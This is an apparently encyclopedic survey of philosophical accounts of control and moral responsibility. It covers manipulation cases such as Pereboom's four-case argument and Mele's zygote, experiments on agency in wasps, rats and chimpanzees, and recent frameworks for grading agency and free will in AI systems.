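Frankfurt accepted that such agents are responsible. He wrote in 2002 that if someone is wholeheartedly behind the desire he acts on, then as far as responsibility is concerned "it really does not matter how he got that way". He added that the person's desires and attitudes must be fairly well integrated into his psychology as a whole, or they are not genuinely his. Sally's new values would pass this test, but a single murderous urge in an otherwise gentle mind would not. This implies that victims of manipulation have an excuse if the manipulator was careless but lose it if he was thorough, which many people will find hard to accept.

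Talbert defends a similar conclusion, following Peter Strawson in thinking that blame responds to the good or ill will that people show one another. Suppose that Beth, in her new zeal for success, deliberately injures Ann to hold up Ann's research. According to Talbert, if we say that Ann may not blame Beth, we are asking Ann to treat the injury like an accident or an attack by a wild animal, even though Beth weighed Ann's interests against her own and decided that Ann's didn't matter.

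Talbert does excuse some victims of manipulation. In the film *The Manchurian Candidate*, brainwashed soldiers carry out orders that have nothing to do with their own values, so their actions show no ill will. Someone who acts on an implanted urge that she can't resist and sees no reason to satisfy may also be blameless. Both excuses depend on how the action came about at the time, and would be just as good if nobody had manipulated the agent.

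This is a strong argument that Beth's contempt for Ann is real and her own, but it less clearly settles whether she is accountable. In Watson's terms, the injury may be attributable to her even if it is unfair to hold her accountable for acting on values the dean chose.

Talbert also asks when Beth would become responsible if she isn't at first. She could hardly live for ten years without deserving praise or blame for anything, and Mele himself sometimes says only that manipulated agents are not responsible "for a time". But Beth already has the psychological sophistication of an adult, so it isn't obvious what more she needs in order to be responsible. The many decisions she makes about how to live over those ten years might seem to be enough, but she will have based them on the implanted values. If the origin of those values excuses her first decision, we need to know why it doesn't excuse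 the later ones.

### Pereboom's four cases

Derk Pereboom uses cases of manipulation to argue that nobody is responsible for anything if determinism is true. By responsibility he means deserving praise or blame simply for having acted as one did, regardless of any good the praise or blame might do. In all four of his cases, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. Plum acts in character and on desires he endorses, none of them irresistible. He also responds to reasons and can generally regulate his behaviour by moral reasons.

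1. In Case 1, neuroscientists directly produce the reasoning that leads Plum to kill White, and he is not responsible for killing her.
2. In Case 2, neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but do not control him directly. This makes no difference to his responsibility.
3. In Case 3, Plum's home and community gave him the same character through rigorous training when he was too young to resist. This makes no difference either.
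4. In Case 4, Plum had a normal upbringing in a world where determinism is true. This makes no difference either.
5. So Plum is not responsible in any of the cases, and the best explanation is that factors beyond his control determined his decision.
6. If determinism is true, factors beyond our control determine everything we do, so nobody is responsible for anything.

Frankfurt would reject step 1. Fischer and Mele accept it but look for a difference between the cases, a strategy Michael McKenna calls a soft-line reply. Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* also describes Fischer's strategy this way, at least initially. According to McKenna's *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, Fischer and Mele worry that the scientists in Case 1 bypass Plum's agency altogether, which would be a reason to reject step 2. Mele and Ishtiyaque Haji also worry that Plum has the wrong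 kind of history in Case 2, and they could reject step 3 on that ground.

Other critics object to the explanation in step 5. Suppose there was a small, undetermined chance that Plum would faint just before he decided. Then nothing determined his decision, but he seems no more responsible than before. This is less of a problem for Pereboom than for incompatibilists who believe that people are responsible, because he argues separately that we lack the necessary kind of free will even if determinism is false. But he would still need an explanation that covers more than determinism.

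### McKenna's hard line

McKenna thinks soft-line replies only postpone the problem. If Fischer names a condition that Plum fails to meet, Pereboom can usually redescribe the scientists' work so that Plum meets it. McKenna therefore recommends a hard-line reply, which resists step 1. He argues in the reverse order, starting with the ordinary deterministic case and working back to the manipulation case.

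McKenna begins with Case 4, where Plum is a normal adult capable of remorse, pride and resentment. An open-minded person who is undecided about determinism should also be undecided about whether Plum is responsible in this case. Pereboom himself says that nothing relevant changes between neighbouring cases, so she should be undecided about Cases 3, 2 and 1 as well, and step 1 is not established. McKenna only needs to cast enough doubt on the claim that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1, so he doesn't claim that Plum is.

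Pereboom replies that there are two ways to be undecided. A confirmed agnostic believes that no further inquiry could settle the matter, and she should indeed remain undecided throughout. But someone who is still inquiring should be open to considerations that clarify the matter, and Case 1 might provide one, because Plum's lack of responsibility is easier to see there.

McKenna grants that Case 1 carries some weight, but he thinks other cases support the opposite conclusion. People change drastically after a religious conversion, the birth of a child or a bereavement, often without any chance to accept or reject the change, and we still hold them responsible. He describes a woman whose parent died slowly during the early, brutal years of chemotherapy. The experience taught her not to waste her life, and she regards it as a source of her freedom. Pereboom accepts that denying her responsibility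 is a disadvantage of his view. McKenna adds that our intuitions developed alongside ordinary practices, so they should be more reliable about her than about a professor under remote control.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that an inquirer begins 50 per cent confident that Plum is responsible in Case 4 and 5 per cent confident that he is in Case 1. If she accepts steps 2 to 4, she must end up with the same confidence in every case. But those steps don't determine whether it should be 5 per cent, 50 per cent or something in between. That depends on which of her initial judgements she trusts more. So McKenna has shown that the argument is not a proof, but Pereboom can still reasonably say that it moves some people towards his view.

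### Ernie, who had no earlier values

Beth and Sally both had values of their own before someone replaced those values. In Mele's zygote argument, the agent has no earlier values to replace. Diana, a goddess who knows the laws of nature and the exact state of her deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She creates a zygote in a woman called Mary, knowing that it will grow into Ernie and that his actions will bring about the event. Many people think that Ernie is not responsible for what he does. But he seems to differ in no relevant way from anyone else in a deterministic universe, so it would follow that nobody there is responsible.

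Ernie has no special excuse on a historical account, because he grew up normally and nobody interfered with his mind. Defenders of such an account can say either that he is responsible or that Diana's plan excuses him. McKenna reports that Fischer has given the first answer to the zygote argument, much as McKenna answers Pereboom.

Sally's manipulator may not be what excuses her, because we can often construct a similar case without a manipulator. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who is as sweet as Sally until an electromagnetic storm changes her values overnight in the same way. *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* also discusses cases in which a force that is not an agent produces the change. If Natalie seems as blameless as Sally, then Sally's excuse can't be that someone planned the killing. Removing Diana has a different effect. If the same zygote had formed in the usual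 way, most people would hold Ernie responsible. So our reactions to Sally and to Ernie probably have different sources. An incompatibilist will answer that thinking about Diana merely makes us notice that Ernie wouldn't be responsible even if his origin were ordinary.

### Taking responsibility for a mechanism

Guidance control requires a mechanism that is the agent's own, and according to Fischer and Ravizza, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. In ordinary speech this might mean owning up to something, but Fischer and Ravizza mean that the agent comes to see herself in a certain way when she acts from that kind of mechanism, and they set three conditions:

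- She sees herself as an agent whose choices and actions have effects in the world.
- She sees herself as an apt target for attitudes such as resentment and gratitude.
- She bases these beliefs on her evidence in an appropriate way.

A child might meet these conditions by learning that the vase broke because he threw the ball, and that his mother's anger was fair. He doesn't have to repeat this process for each new action, because he has taken responsibility for a kind of mechanism.

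To apply this to Beth, we must again decide how to describe the mechanism she acts from. If it is ordinary practical reasoning, she took responsibility for that mechanism long before the dean interfered, and she is responsible now. If it is reasoning with implanted values, she has not yet taken responsibility for it. Fischer and Ravizza would favour a description that excuses her, since they say brainwashing produces a mechanism that is not the agent's own. On that description, she might over the years take responsibility for her new way of reasoning, which would help to answer Talbert's question about when she becomes responsible.

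Mele doubts that the beliefs need the right origin. He describes Phil, a kind man who is convinced, for philosophical reasons, that nobody is an apt target for praise or blame. One night surgeons implant in him the belief that he is an apt target. The next morning he helps to build a house for charity, as he often does at weekends, and thinks he deserves some credit for it. It would be hard to persuade most people that the belief's origin means he deserves none. One could add that, by Fischer and Ravizza's standard, Phil also failed to take responsibility on all the earlier weekends, when he lacked the belief, but he seems to deserve credit for those too.

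### Values that bypass the agent

Mele's own condition rules out certain kinds of history, such as Beth's. People can usually assess their values, endorse them, and keep or abandon them, but the brainwashers bypassed these capacities in Beth. In his 1995 discussion, it also mattered that she couldn't get rid of the new values afterwards. Bypassing alone can't excuse someone, since advertising, moods and other people's habits often affect what we want without our assessing them. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* points out that bypassing theorists don't have to claim that it does. Suppose Carl has promised himself six months without snacks, someone secretly makes him slightly hungrier, and he eats one. If he could easily have resisted, he is still responsible for breaking his promise.

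Mele therefore proposes a narrower condition. An agent is not responsible for an action if all of the following are true:

1. For years, his values ruled out even a desire to do that sort of thing.
2. He was responsible for having those values.
3. Very recent manipulation, to which he did not consent and for which he was not responsible, transformed his values so that the action attracted him.
4. Because of his new values, he either can't bring himself to do otherwise or can do so only thanks to other values that the manipulators gave him.

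Sally meets all four conditions if she was responsible for her gentle character. Beth may not meet them all, because a less devoted philosopher could still have wanted to spend the occasional weekend at her desk. The condition is meant only to show that history sometimes matters, and it leaves open whether many less drastic cases are excusable. The words "very recent" also leave Talbert's question unanswered, because they allow that Sally could eventually become responsible but don't explain why.

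### Agents without a past

Mele imagines an agent with no past, Athena, who comes into existence by magic as an adult with beliefs, desires and values that she is able to shed. Is she responsible if she acts at once? Davidson would have said that she has no thoughts, because thoughts get their content from a history of dealings with the world. To avoid this objection, Mele also imagines "minutelings". Scientists grow unconscious human bodies for years, then give each one a copy of a real person's psychology, including false memories. Each minuteling lives for at most a minute, which is long enough to make a serious moral decision.

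Such agents are a problem for any account on which the right kind of past is *necessary* for responsibility. A minuteling could have every belief that Fischer and Ravizza require without having acquired any of them through its own experience. Fischer and Ravizza must then say that it is not responsible for its decision, even if it deliberates exactly as a responsible person would. Mele takes no position on whether Athena or the minutelings are responsible, and his condition doesn't require him to, since they have no earlier values for anyone to override.

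But this makes it hard for Mele to justify treating Athena and Sally differently. Suppose Athena comes into existence with Chuck's values and kills someone on the same afternoon as Sally. Neither of them had any part in forming the values she acts on. If Athena might be responsible and Sally isn't, the difference must be that Sally used to be gentle. We pity Sally for this because the psychologists took something from her, but it is harder to see why it should reduce her control over the killing.

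### Upbringing

Nobody chooses the values she starts life with, so a historical account must explain how parents differ from the dean, and sometimes they are uncomfortably similar. Watson wrote about Robert Alton Harris, a murderer whose crimes horrify readers until they learn of the abuse he suffered as a child. Wolf imagined JoJo, who was raised by a vicious dictator and as a result can't see that his cruelty is wrong. But Wolf excuses JoJo because he can't now recognise moral reasons, and his childhood matters only because it caused that inability. A structural account can explain many real cases this way. Someone whose upbringing left her sane and able to see what she owes to others would not have this excuse.

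A historical account also can't require people to be responsible for whatever makes them choose as they do. Galen Strawson argues that true responsibility would require this. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his argument, a person would need an earlier choice to explain why certain options seem worth choosing, a still earlier one to explain that choice, and so on, until she would have to have created herself. Strawson concludes that nobody is ultimately responsible. Anyone who thinks that children grow into responsible people must reject his requirement, because a child's first responsible action comes from a state of mind that the child was not yet responsible for.

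Mele and McKenna disagree about such first actions. Mickey, a nice little boy, does a playmate a kindness, and this is arguably the first thing for which he is responsible. Mike does the same, but he was a little rascal until last night, when manipulators gave him values that match Mickey's. McKenna argues that the origin of their values can't matter, because the values each boy starts with are just luck. Mele thinks Mike deserves no credit. To show why, he reverses the example and has manipulators give Mickey the rascal's values overnight. Blaming Mickey for being unkind the next morning would seem unfair, and Mele suggests this is partly because Mickey had already done a little to shape his old values by learning from the consequences of his actions.

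This is plausibly how upbringing differs from brainwashing, although the difference is one of degree. A child who is told to share his toys can try it, resent it, see how his friends react and gradually make up his own mind. The more his parents prevent this, the more they resemble the dean, and the community in Pereboom's third case prevented nearly all of it.

### Can history reduce control, or only responsibility?

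If Beth is an exact psychological duplicate of Ann, they have the same degree of control over what they do this afternoon, whether we measure it by success rates or by responsiveness to reasons. Frankfurt likewise denied that how freely someone acts depends on where the conditions that lead him to choose came from.

Some philosophers think that manipulation reduces an agent's responsibility without eliminating it. Cyr argues that compatibilists must say this about certain cases. Montminy and Tinney say that Plum is less to blame in Case 1 because doing the right thing was harder for him, since he would refrain from killing in only a small proportion of similar situations where he stood to gain. But a man who had acquired the same dispositions naturally would refrain in the same proportion, so Plum's history affects this measure only through the dispositions it gave him.

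Patrick Todd uses the idea of reduced blame against compatibilism. If Ernie is even slightly less to blame because of how he came to be, then under determinism so is everyone else. Todd thinks compatibilists can't accept this. Capes and Tierney reply that compatibilists can, because people could deserve less blame than we usually suppose and still deserve some.

In 2004, McKenna suggested instead that victims of manipulation are just as responsible for what they do afterwards, but are responsible for fewer things. Ann may be responsible both for working all weekend and for being the sort of person who does, while Beth is responsible only for the work. This distinguishes control over an action from control over what one becomes, and the second kind clearly comes in degrees that depend on history. Ann had a good deal of it and Mickey a little, while Beth had none over the values the dean chose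 for her. We need to know only what Sally is like now to tell whether she could stop herself from killing again, but we have reason to ask what happened the night before when deciding how far to hold the first killing against her.

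## What kinds of control do animals have?

Sally, Fred and the poker player are all adult humans, who can usually carry out plans, take sides among their motives and weigh reasons. Other animals often have some of these abilities without the others.

Shepherd suggests that agents are systems that we can appropriately hold to standards. On this view, one of the simplest candidates is the paramecium, a single cell that swims by beating the tiny hairs on its surface. When it runs into an obstacle, it backs away and swims off in a slightly different, random direction. The cell can succeed or fail at getting past the obstacle, and a biologist can reasonably treat this as its goal if it helps the cell survive or reproduce, though hardly anyone would call the behavior rational.

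Meeting a standard does not by itself make a system an agent. Shepherd imagines a system that needs to fall into small gaps in a surface but can only move blindly in one direction. Very occasionally it reaches a gap, which may be all it needs, but that brings it no closer to being an agent. The paramecium comes closer because its movements are reliable and make sense given what it has sensed. Tyler Burge thinks this already makes it a primitive agent. Shepherd leaves the question open, because a paramecium's splitting in two is no less complicated or important than its swimming, yet few people would call splitting an action.

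At the next level, an animal perceives the object it acts on, and so has some perspective on its own goal. Shepherd thinks standards of practical rationality may begin to apply here. But the animal, like the wasp in his example, may still have only one fixed way of pursuing the goal.

### The wasp and the cricket

A female digger wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to her burrow. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside for a moment, then comes out and pulls it in. In a story that Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made famous, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside. She drags it back to the entrance and goes in again without it, and she repeats this forty times if the experimenter keeps moving the cricket. Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish", after the wasp genus *Sphex*, for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical.

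In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported the forty repetitions in 1879. But Fabre also found that wasps from another colony of the same species dragged the cricket straight in after a few trials. George and Elizabeth Peckham later tested an American wasp that did the same after four to seven trials. The popular version comes from a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge, who left out the Peckhams' result even though his apparent source described it in the same paragraph as Fabre's.

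The most thorough test that Keijzer found is Jane Brockmann's, from 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps up to 15 times each. Twelve wasps repeated the visit every time, ten broke the routine and dragged the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the routine had a purpose, because prey can easily get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards. In some species, the wasp goes inside partly to turn round.

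Some wasps are rigid in this way, but only in one small step of what they do. Gerard Baerends got wasps of another species to repeat the step up to twenty times, but these wasps also looked after several nests at once and could learn from a single inspection how many caterpillars each nest still needed. If we measure control by a success rate, as Shepherd does, such a wasp scores badly when someone keeps moving her prey and well in most other circumstances. Shepherd points out that we can put any animal, including a human, in circumstances where it systematically fails.

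### What rats respond to

Rats can be flexible in one respect and rigid in another. In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley describes two behaviors rats use to get food and how each changes with the situation.

| What the rat does | If doing this no longer brings food | If the food becomes associated with nausea |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the place where food arrives | Keeps going | Goes less, at once |
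| Presses a lever | Presses less | Presses as before until it has tasted the food again |

Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argue that when a rat presses a lever for food and then goes to where the food arrives, only the lever pressing is intentional action, because only it depends on what the rat has learned about how to get food. But when the rat stops liking the food, its approach to the food changes at once, while its lever pressing does not. A single score for how well rats respond to reasons would hide this difference.

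Rats can also seem to reason by elimination. Researchers give a rat a sweetened drink of orange and lime, and later an unsweetened lime drink. The rat then prefers plain orange to plain lime, as if it had worked out that the sweetness came from one of the two flavours and, since it wasn't the lime, must have come from the orange. Shepherd reports a simpler explanation, based on experiments by Dwyer and colleagues (1998). The taste of lime reminds the rat of orange and sweetness together, which strengthens the link between them even though the lime drink isn't sweet.

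The rat therefore acts in accordance with a norm of reasoning without following it. On the account Shepherd draws on, an animal follows a rule of inference when it moves from one thought to another because of how the thoughts are structured, even if it doesn't know that it is following a rule. For example, a monkey whose goal is to eat any ripe fruit might see that a particular fruit is ripe and so form the goal of eating it.

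Chimpanzees may do better than rats at elimination. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, Jones and Call (2024) let chimpanzees choose one of two cups, then offered them a smaller but certain reward instead. The chimpanzees were more likely to accept it if they had not seen which cup the food went into. They also adjusted their choices after learning about the cup they had not chosen. Association could explain this adjustment, since an empty cup might remind them of the other cup and the food. But their willingness to settle for the smaller reward suggests that they distinguished a guess from something they knew.

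### Islands of practical rationality

According to Hurley, an animal can act for reasons of its own if it can combine goals and means flexibly and can make mistakes. A thermostat meets the first condition in a simple way but not the second, since nothing in its workings determines whether it is pursuing one target badly or another well. An animal that meets both conditions may still be unable to apply what it understands in one kind of situation to another. Hurley calls the situations in which it can act for reasons "islands of practical rationality".

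She illustrates this with two tests of chimpanzees. In the cooperative one, a helper watches someone hide food in one of two boxes, then indicates the right box to the chimpanzee, who could not see where the food was hidden. Chimpanzees readily learn to follow this advice. In the crucial trials, the helper leaves, someone swaps the boxes while the chimpanzee watches, and the helper returns and indicates the wrong box. The chimpanzee should choose the other one. Children over five generally do, but children under four and chimpanzees do not.

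In the competitive test, a subordinate chimpanzee and a dominant one want the same food. The subordinate can see where the food is and whether the dominant was watching when someone hid or moved it. Subordinates went more often for food that the dominant had not seen. They might have been avoiding anything a dominant had looked at, but *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes an experiment by Kaminski and colleagues that rules this out. Two chimpanzees took turns choosing from three buckets, two of which held food. Both had seen one piece hidden, and only the subject had seen the other. When her competitor had chosen first, out of her sight, the subject avoided the piece they both knew about, which the competitor had probably taken.

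Hurley suggests that evolution may have equipped chimpanzees to reason about what others have seen when they compete, but not when they cooperate. Shepherd cites work by Melis and colleagues (2006) as a reason for doubt. In an experiment that Alicia Melis, Brian Hare and Michael Tomasello published that year, chimpanzees recruited a partner when they could not get food alone, and chose the more effective of two partners they had worked with before. So chimpanzees can make sensible choices about cooperation, but these choices did not require them to work out what a partner believed, so the experiment does not explain why they failed with the mistaken helper. That task may just have been harder, because the chimpanzee has to infer the right answer from a wrong one, while a subordinate competing for food only has to avoid what her rival knows about.

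Hurley's other example involves self-control. Sarah Boysen let a chimpanzee called Sheba indicate one of two dishes of sweets. Another chimpanzee then got the sweets in that dish, and Sheba got the rest. Sheba kept indicating the larger amount, and so kept getting the smaller one. When Boysen replaced the sweets with numerals, which Sheba had already learned, Sheba immediately began to choose the smaller number. When the sweets returned, she went back to indicating the larger amount.

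Perhaps Sheba understood throughout that she should choose the smaller amount but could not stop herself from reaching for the larger. If so, in Fischer and Ravizza's terms, she was receptive to the reason but did not react to it. Hurley prefers the view that the reason was not available to Sheba until the numerals were used, which would make her failure one of receptivity. Hurley's evidence is a later test with five chimpanzees that paired a dish of sweets with a numeral. If the chimpanzees had trouble resisting sweets, they should have found this test especially hard. But three did as well as with two numerals, and only one of the other two was biased towards the sweets. With so few animals, the question remains open.

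### When the evidence turns out to be bad

In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) tested whether chimpanzees change their minds for good reasons. Each chimpanzee got a clue that food was in one box and made a choice, then got a clue for another box and chose again. In the first experiment, the stronger clue was seeing the food through glass and the weaker one was hearing a rattle. In the second, the stronger clue was hearing a rattle and the weaker one was seeing traces of food. In both experiments, the chimpanzees changed their choice more often when the stronger clue came second, so they were not simply trusting sight over sound.

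The chimpanzees also remembered the weaker clue. When the experimenters took away the box with the strong clue, they mostly chose the box with the weak clue over an empty one, according to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*. The chimpanzees were also less likely to change their minds after hearing the same box rattle twice than after getting a new kind of clue.

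The last experiment tested how chimpanzees respond when a clue turns out to be worthless. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract, describes the design, which involved 22 chimpanzees. After a chimpanzee chose a box because it rattled, the experimenter revealed either a stone or a leaf. The chimpanzees were more likely to switch boxes after seeing the stone. The leaf is an important control because neither object is food, but only the stone could have made the noise. To treat the two differently, a chimpanzee apparently has to connect the stone with the rattle. In another version, chimpanzees saw what looked like food through blurry glass and switched more often if it turned out to be a picture of an apple.

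Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees evaluate evidence metacognitively, by thinking about their own thinking. But Christopher Peacocke had already described a similar case that does not require metacognition. A four-year-old believes his toy is in the cupboard because it is usually kept there. Then he remembers that his aunt is staying and that she puts toys in the wrong place. He realises that the usual place is now poor evidence of where the toy is, and gives up his belief. Peacocke calls this second-tier thought. The boy thinks about what supports what, but doesn't have to think about his own beliefs. The chimpanzee might likewise realise only that a rattle from a stone is no sign of food.

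Burge reserves the term "critical reasoning" for reasoning in which the thinker is sometimes aware of her reasons as reasons and reviews them, as people do when they check a proof. He thinks that animals and small children reason without this awareness. Chimpanzees seem to do more than the rats, which only act in accordance with a norm, but the experiments have not shown that the chimpanzees are critical reasoners in Burge's sense.

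Even second-tier thought may be uncommon in animals. In *Nonverbal Rationality?*, Blakey and colleagues (2025) tested dogs, pigs and two-year-old children with one informant who always indicated the correct screen and another who did so only half the time. *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence* reports that none of the three groups trusted the unreliable informant less in a new situation.

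### Checking before choosing

Animals can also monitor how much they know. In 2001, Robert Hampton reported that rhesus monkeys did better on memory tests they had chosen to take than on tests they could not decline. Researchers have found related behaviour in dolphins and rats, and even honeybees avoid difficult choices. But an animal could learn to decline a test whenever it notices itself hesitating, without thinking about what it knows.

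In *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, O'Madagain, Helming and colleagues (2022) used a task that makes this explanation less likely. Apes looked through windows at two rewards in boxes and chose the one that seemed bigger. The experimenter then turned the boxes, and on some trials lenses made the other reward look bigger. Before making a final choice, the apes could look in from above, and they did so more often when the two views conflicted. Apes and children, analysed together, were also more likely in conflicting trials to look first at the reward they had originally thought was bigger, which suggests they still had their old belief in mind. However, they had learned to look into the boxes in warm-up trials, so hesitation might still have triggered a habit of looking.

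Five-year-old children also checked more often when the views conflicted, but three-year-olds did not. In a second study, a partner chose a different box from the one where the participant had seen the food go. This time three-year-olds rechecked, and apes ignored the disagreement, so we cannot say that either group is simply better at monitoring its decisions.

The 2026 abstract also reports that chimpanzees sometimes take account of others' choices. They changed their minds more often when only a competitor had evidence than when only they did. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043), but it fits with O'Madagain and colleagues' study, in which the apes had good evidence of their own.

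### Are animals wantons?

Frankfurt's view is that animals are wantons, meaning that they don't care which of their desires moves them to act. None of the evidence so far refutes this, because an ape can keep careful track of what it knows without caring which of its desires moves it.

Some experiments on self-control come closer to showing that animals have second-order volitions. In 2007, Theodore Evans and Michael Beran let sweets pile up in front of chimpanzees until the chimpanzees took them. The chimpanzees waited longer when they had toys, and played with the toys more when the sweets were within reach than when they were not. Perhaps they wanted to stop the urge to grab the sweets from moving them to act, which would be a second-order volition. But they may only have wanted more sweets and found that playing helped them wait. This simpler explanation requires only first-order desires,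 so Frankfurt could still be right.

But we could often explain human self-control in the same way. A man who keeps no alcohol in the house may want only to stay healthy. If we believe that he also wants his craving not to determine what he does, that is mainly because he can tell us. Animals can't tell us, which may be part of why we lack evidence that they have second-order volitions.

Even if Frankfurt was right that animals lack second-order volitions, the label "wanton" can mislead, because it puts a spider in the same class as an adult who doesn't care which desires move him. The adult lacks something people usually have, but nothing has gone wrong with the spider. And if Jaworska is right that caring does not require reflection, some animals may have motives that are fully their own without second-order volitions.

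### Human standards

In *Charting control-space*, Sterelny doubts that we can map the ways animals control their behaviour by asking how far they are intentional agents. He was replying to Hurley's *Animal action in the space of reasons* (2003), an earlier version of her argument. The rats give his doubt some support, because if a rat stops visiting the place where sugar arrives but goes on pressing a lever for it, neither "it wants sugar" nor "it doesn't" describes it well.

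Adult humans don't always meet the standards philosophers associate with them either. Peter Wason showed people four cards marked D, F, 3 and 7, and asked which they should turn over to test the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, but more than 90 per cent get it wrong. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby found that people do much better when a problem of the same form involves catching someone who takes a benefit without meeting a requirement. So people seem to have islands too, though Hurley thinks they also have general abilities they don't always use.

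Deliberation is also a poor general measure of control. People deliberate because they are uncertain and their aims conflict. Shepherd imagines Al, a being that knows everything and is perfectly rational, and so always sees at once what to do without deliberating. If we measured control by how much agents deliberate, Al would rank below an indecisive person.

If we judged each animal only by its own needs and habitat, almost any species that survives would do well. We would miss real differences, such as the one between the wasps that repeated the visit 15 times and those that broke the routine. We can compare these wasps fairly because they belonged to the same species and faced the same problem. Comparing a wasp with a chimpanzee is harder, because a change that is trivial for one may never happen to the other. We can still compare how many kinds of change each can cope with in pursuing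 its own goals, but the result will depend on which changes we count.

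## What do these accounts imply about AI systems?

Apes can keep track of what they know, but they can't explain their reasons. Large language models are nearly the opposite. After developers train them to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text, they can discuss reasons at length, but they do nothing until someone sends them a message. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, points out that animals had to find food and avoid predators before any of them could have complex thoughts. She infers that reasoning depends on initiative in animals only because of how they evolved. Developers are now adding some initiative by building language-model agents, which connect a model to tools and memory so that it can carry out tasks over many steps.

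### Free will without looking at the code

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, applies the same three conditions to machines as to people:

- *Intentional agency.* The system pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities.* It has different courses of action to choose from.
- *Causal control.* Its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

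The third condition requires that the agent would not perform the action without the intention, and that with it, the agent would also perform the action in other similar circumstances. When List raises his arm to vote in a committee, his intention to vote "yes" meets both requirements. The exact state of his neurons fails the first, because he would presumably still have raised his arm if a few of them had fired differently.

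All three conditions concern the agent, not the code or circuits that implement it. This matters most for the second condition, because each state of a deterministic computer fixes the next one. List argues that many states of the circuits can correspond to a single state of the agent. Suppose a program's beliefs and goals are compatible with 1,000 states of its circuits, 600 of which lead to one reply and 400 to another. The exact state of the circuits allows only one reply, but the beliefs and goals alone allow both.

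A spinning coin seems to have alternatives in this sense too, since a rough description of it leaves both heads and tails possible. List can answer that these count as an agent's alternatives only if the best explanation of the system treats it as choosing. The second condition therefore depends largely on the first.

List asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to think a system meets the conditions. He takes this idea from Daniel Dennett, who defines an intentional system as anything we can usefully predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. List thinks this definition makes agency too dependent on the observer. He treats explanatory usefulness as evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself.

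By this test, a thermostat and a simple chess program don't have free will, because we can explain them just as well without mentioning choices. List suggests that a system might have free will, as people do, if it is so complex that nobody could in practice explain it without mentioning choices. But whether such an explanation is feasible depends on who is explaining. If engineers learned to predict a system from its circuits, we would lose some of our evidence that it was an agent, even though the system had not changed. List's better argument is that however well we understand the circuits, a description of them can leave out the states that make the difference to what the system does.

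List's conditions are also quite easy to meet. The nervous climber would have kept his hold on the rope if he had not wanted to be rid of his companion. If that wish always unnerved him, it would also make him let go in similar circumstances. So he seems to have causal control, although he never chose to let go. List accepts that the conditions may need some fine-tuning.

Unlike List, Frank Martela claims that some current AI systems have free will. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela finds that generative AI meets all three conditions. Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?* describes his two examples: Voyager, a language-model agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and an imaginary assassin drone called Spitenik. Martela argues that the only viable way to explain what they do is to suppose that they have goals, face alternatives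 and act on their intentions. This is hard to establish because it requires ruling out every other explanation, including one based on the instructions Voyager's designers wrote for it.

Martela calls this "functional" free will and distinguishes it from a "physical" kind, in which intentions would alter physical chains of causes. List rejects the distinction because he thinks free will belongs only to agents described as agents. Both think free will is not enough for moral responsibility. List thinks responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thought, which he thinks other animals largely lack, even though great apes plausibly have free will.

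### Grading artificial agents

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung replaces the question of whether a system is an agent with five questions about the degree to which it is one. The table applies his five dimensions to a chess program that follows its designers' rules and to a language-model agent that manages someone's email and calendar. Dung himself counts a chess engine as at least minimally goal-directed, and the other entries apply his definitions.

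| Dimension | Chess program | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness: seeking out some states and avoiding others | Yes, and it compares the positions its moves lead to | Yes, but it is unclear whether it compares outcomes or repeats learned habits |
| Autonomy: acting without being set off by someone else, and learning | Low, since someone starts each game and it learns nothing | Higher, since it continues for many steps after one instruction and has learned a great deal |
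| Efficacy: changing the world without help | Low, since it affects only a virtual board | Higher, depending on how closely someone supervises it |
| Planning: making decisions that depend on one another over time | None, because Dung counts only learned planning | Some, depending on how long it can keep to a plan |
| Intentionality: acting for reasons | None | Disputed |

Dung holds that planning adds to agency only if it is flexible, and that flexibility requires the system to have learned what leads to what. A program that looks 20 moves ahead without having learned this gets no credit for planning. A program that learned to play on its own could therefore score higher, even if it plays worse.

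In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) describe AI agents along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Their autonomy scale, based on the one engineers use for self-driving cars, runs from 0, where the system can act only as someone dictates, to 5, where it performs every task without oversight. They grade efficacy by how much a system can change its environment and by whether it acts in a simulation, through people who carry out its suggestions, or in the physical world. The same model can therefore have very different profiles, depending on whether it only recommends trades or can make trades worth millions of dollars.

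This suits Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who want regulators to match oversight to risk, but it measures a system's reach more than its control over what it does. Dung accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, have diminished agency because they score low on efficacy, yet their decisions are no less their own. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also use "autonomy" differently from Gerald Dworkin. They mean acting without outside direction, so a system could reach the top of their scale without caring which of its motives moved it.

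According to Dung, one system has more agency overall than another only if it does at least as well on every dimension and better on at least one. Based on the table, the language-model agent probably doesn't meet this standard relative to the chess program, because it is unclear whether it compares outcomes as well.

### Sampling and choosing

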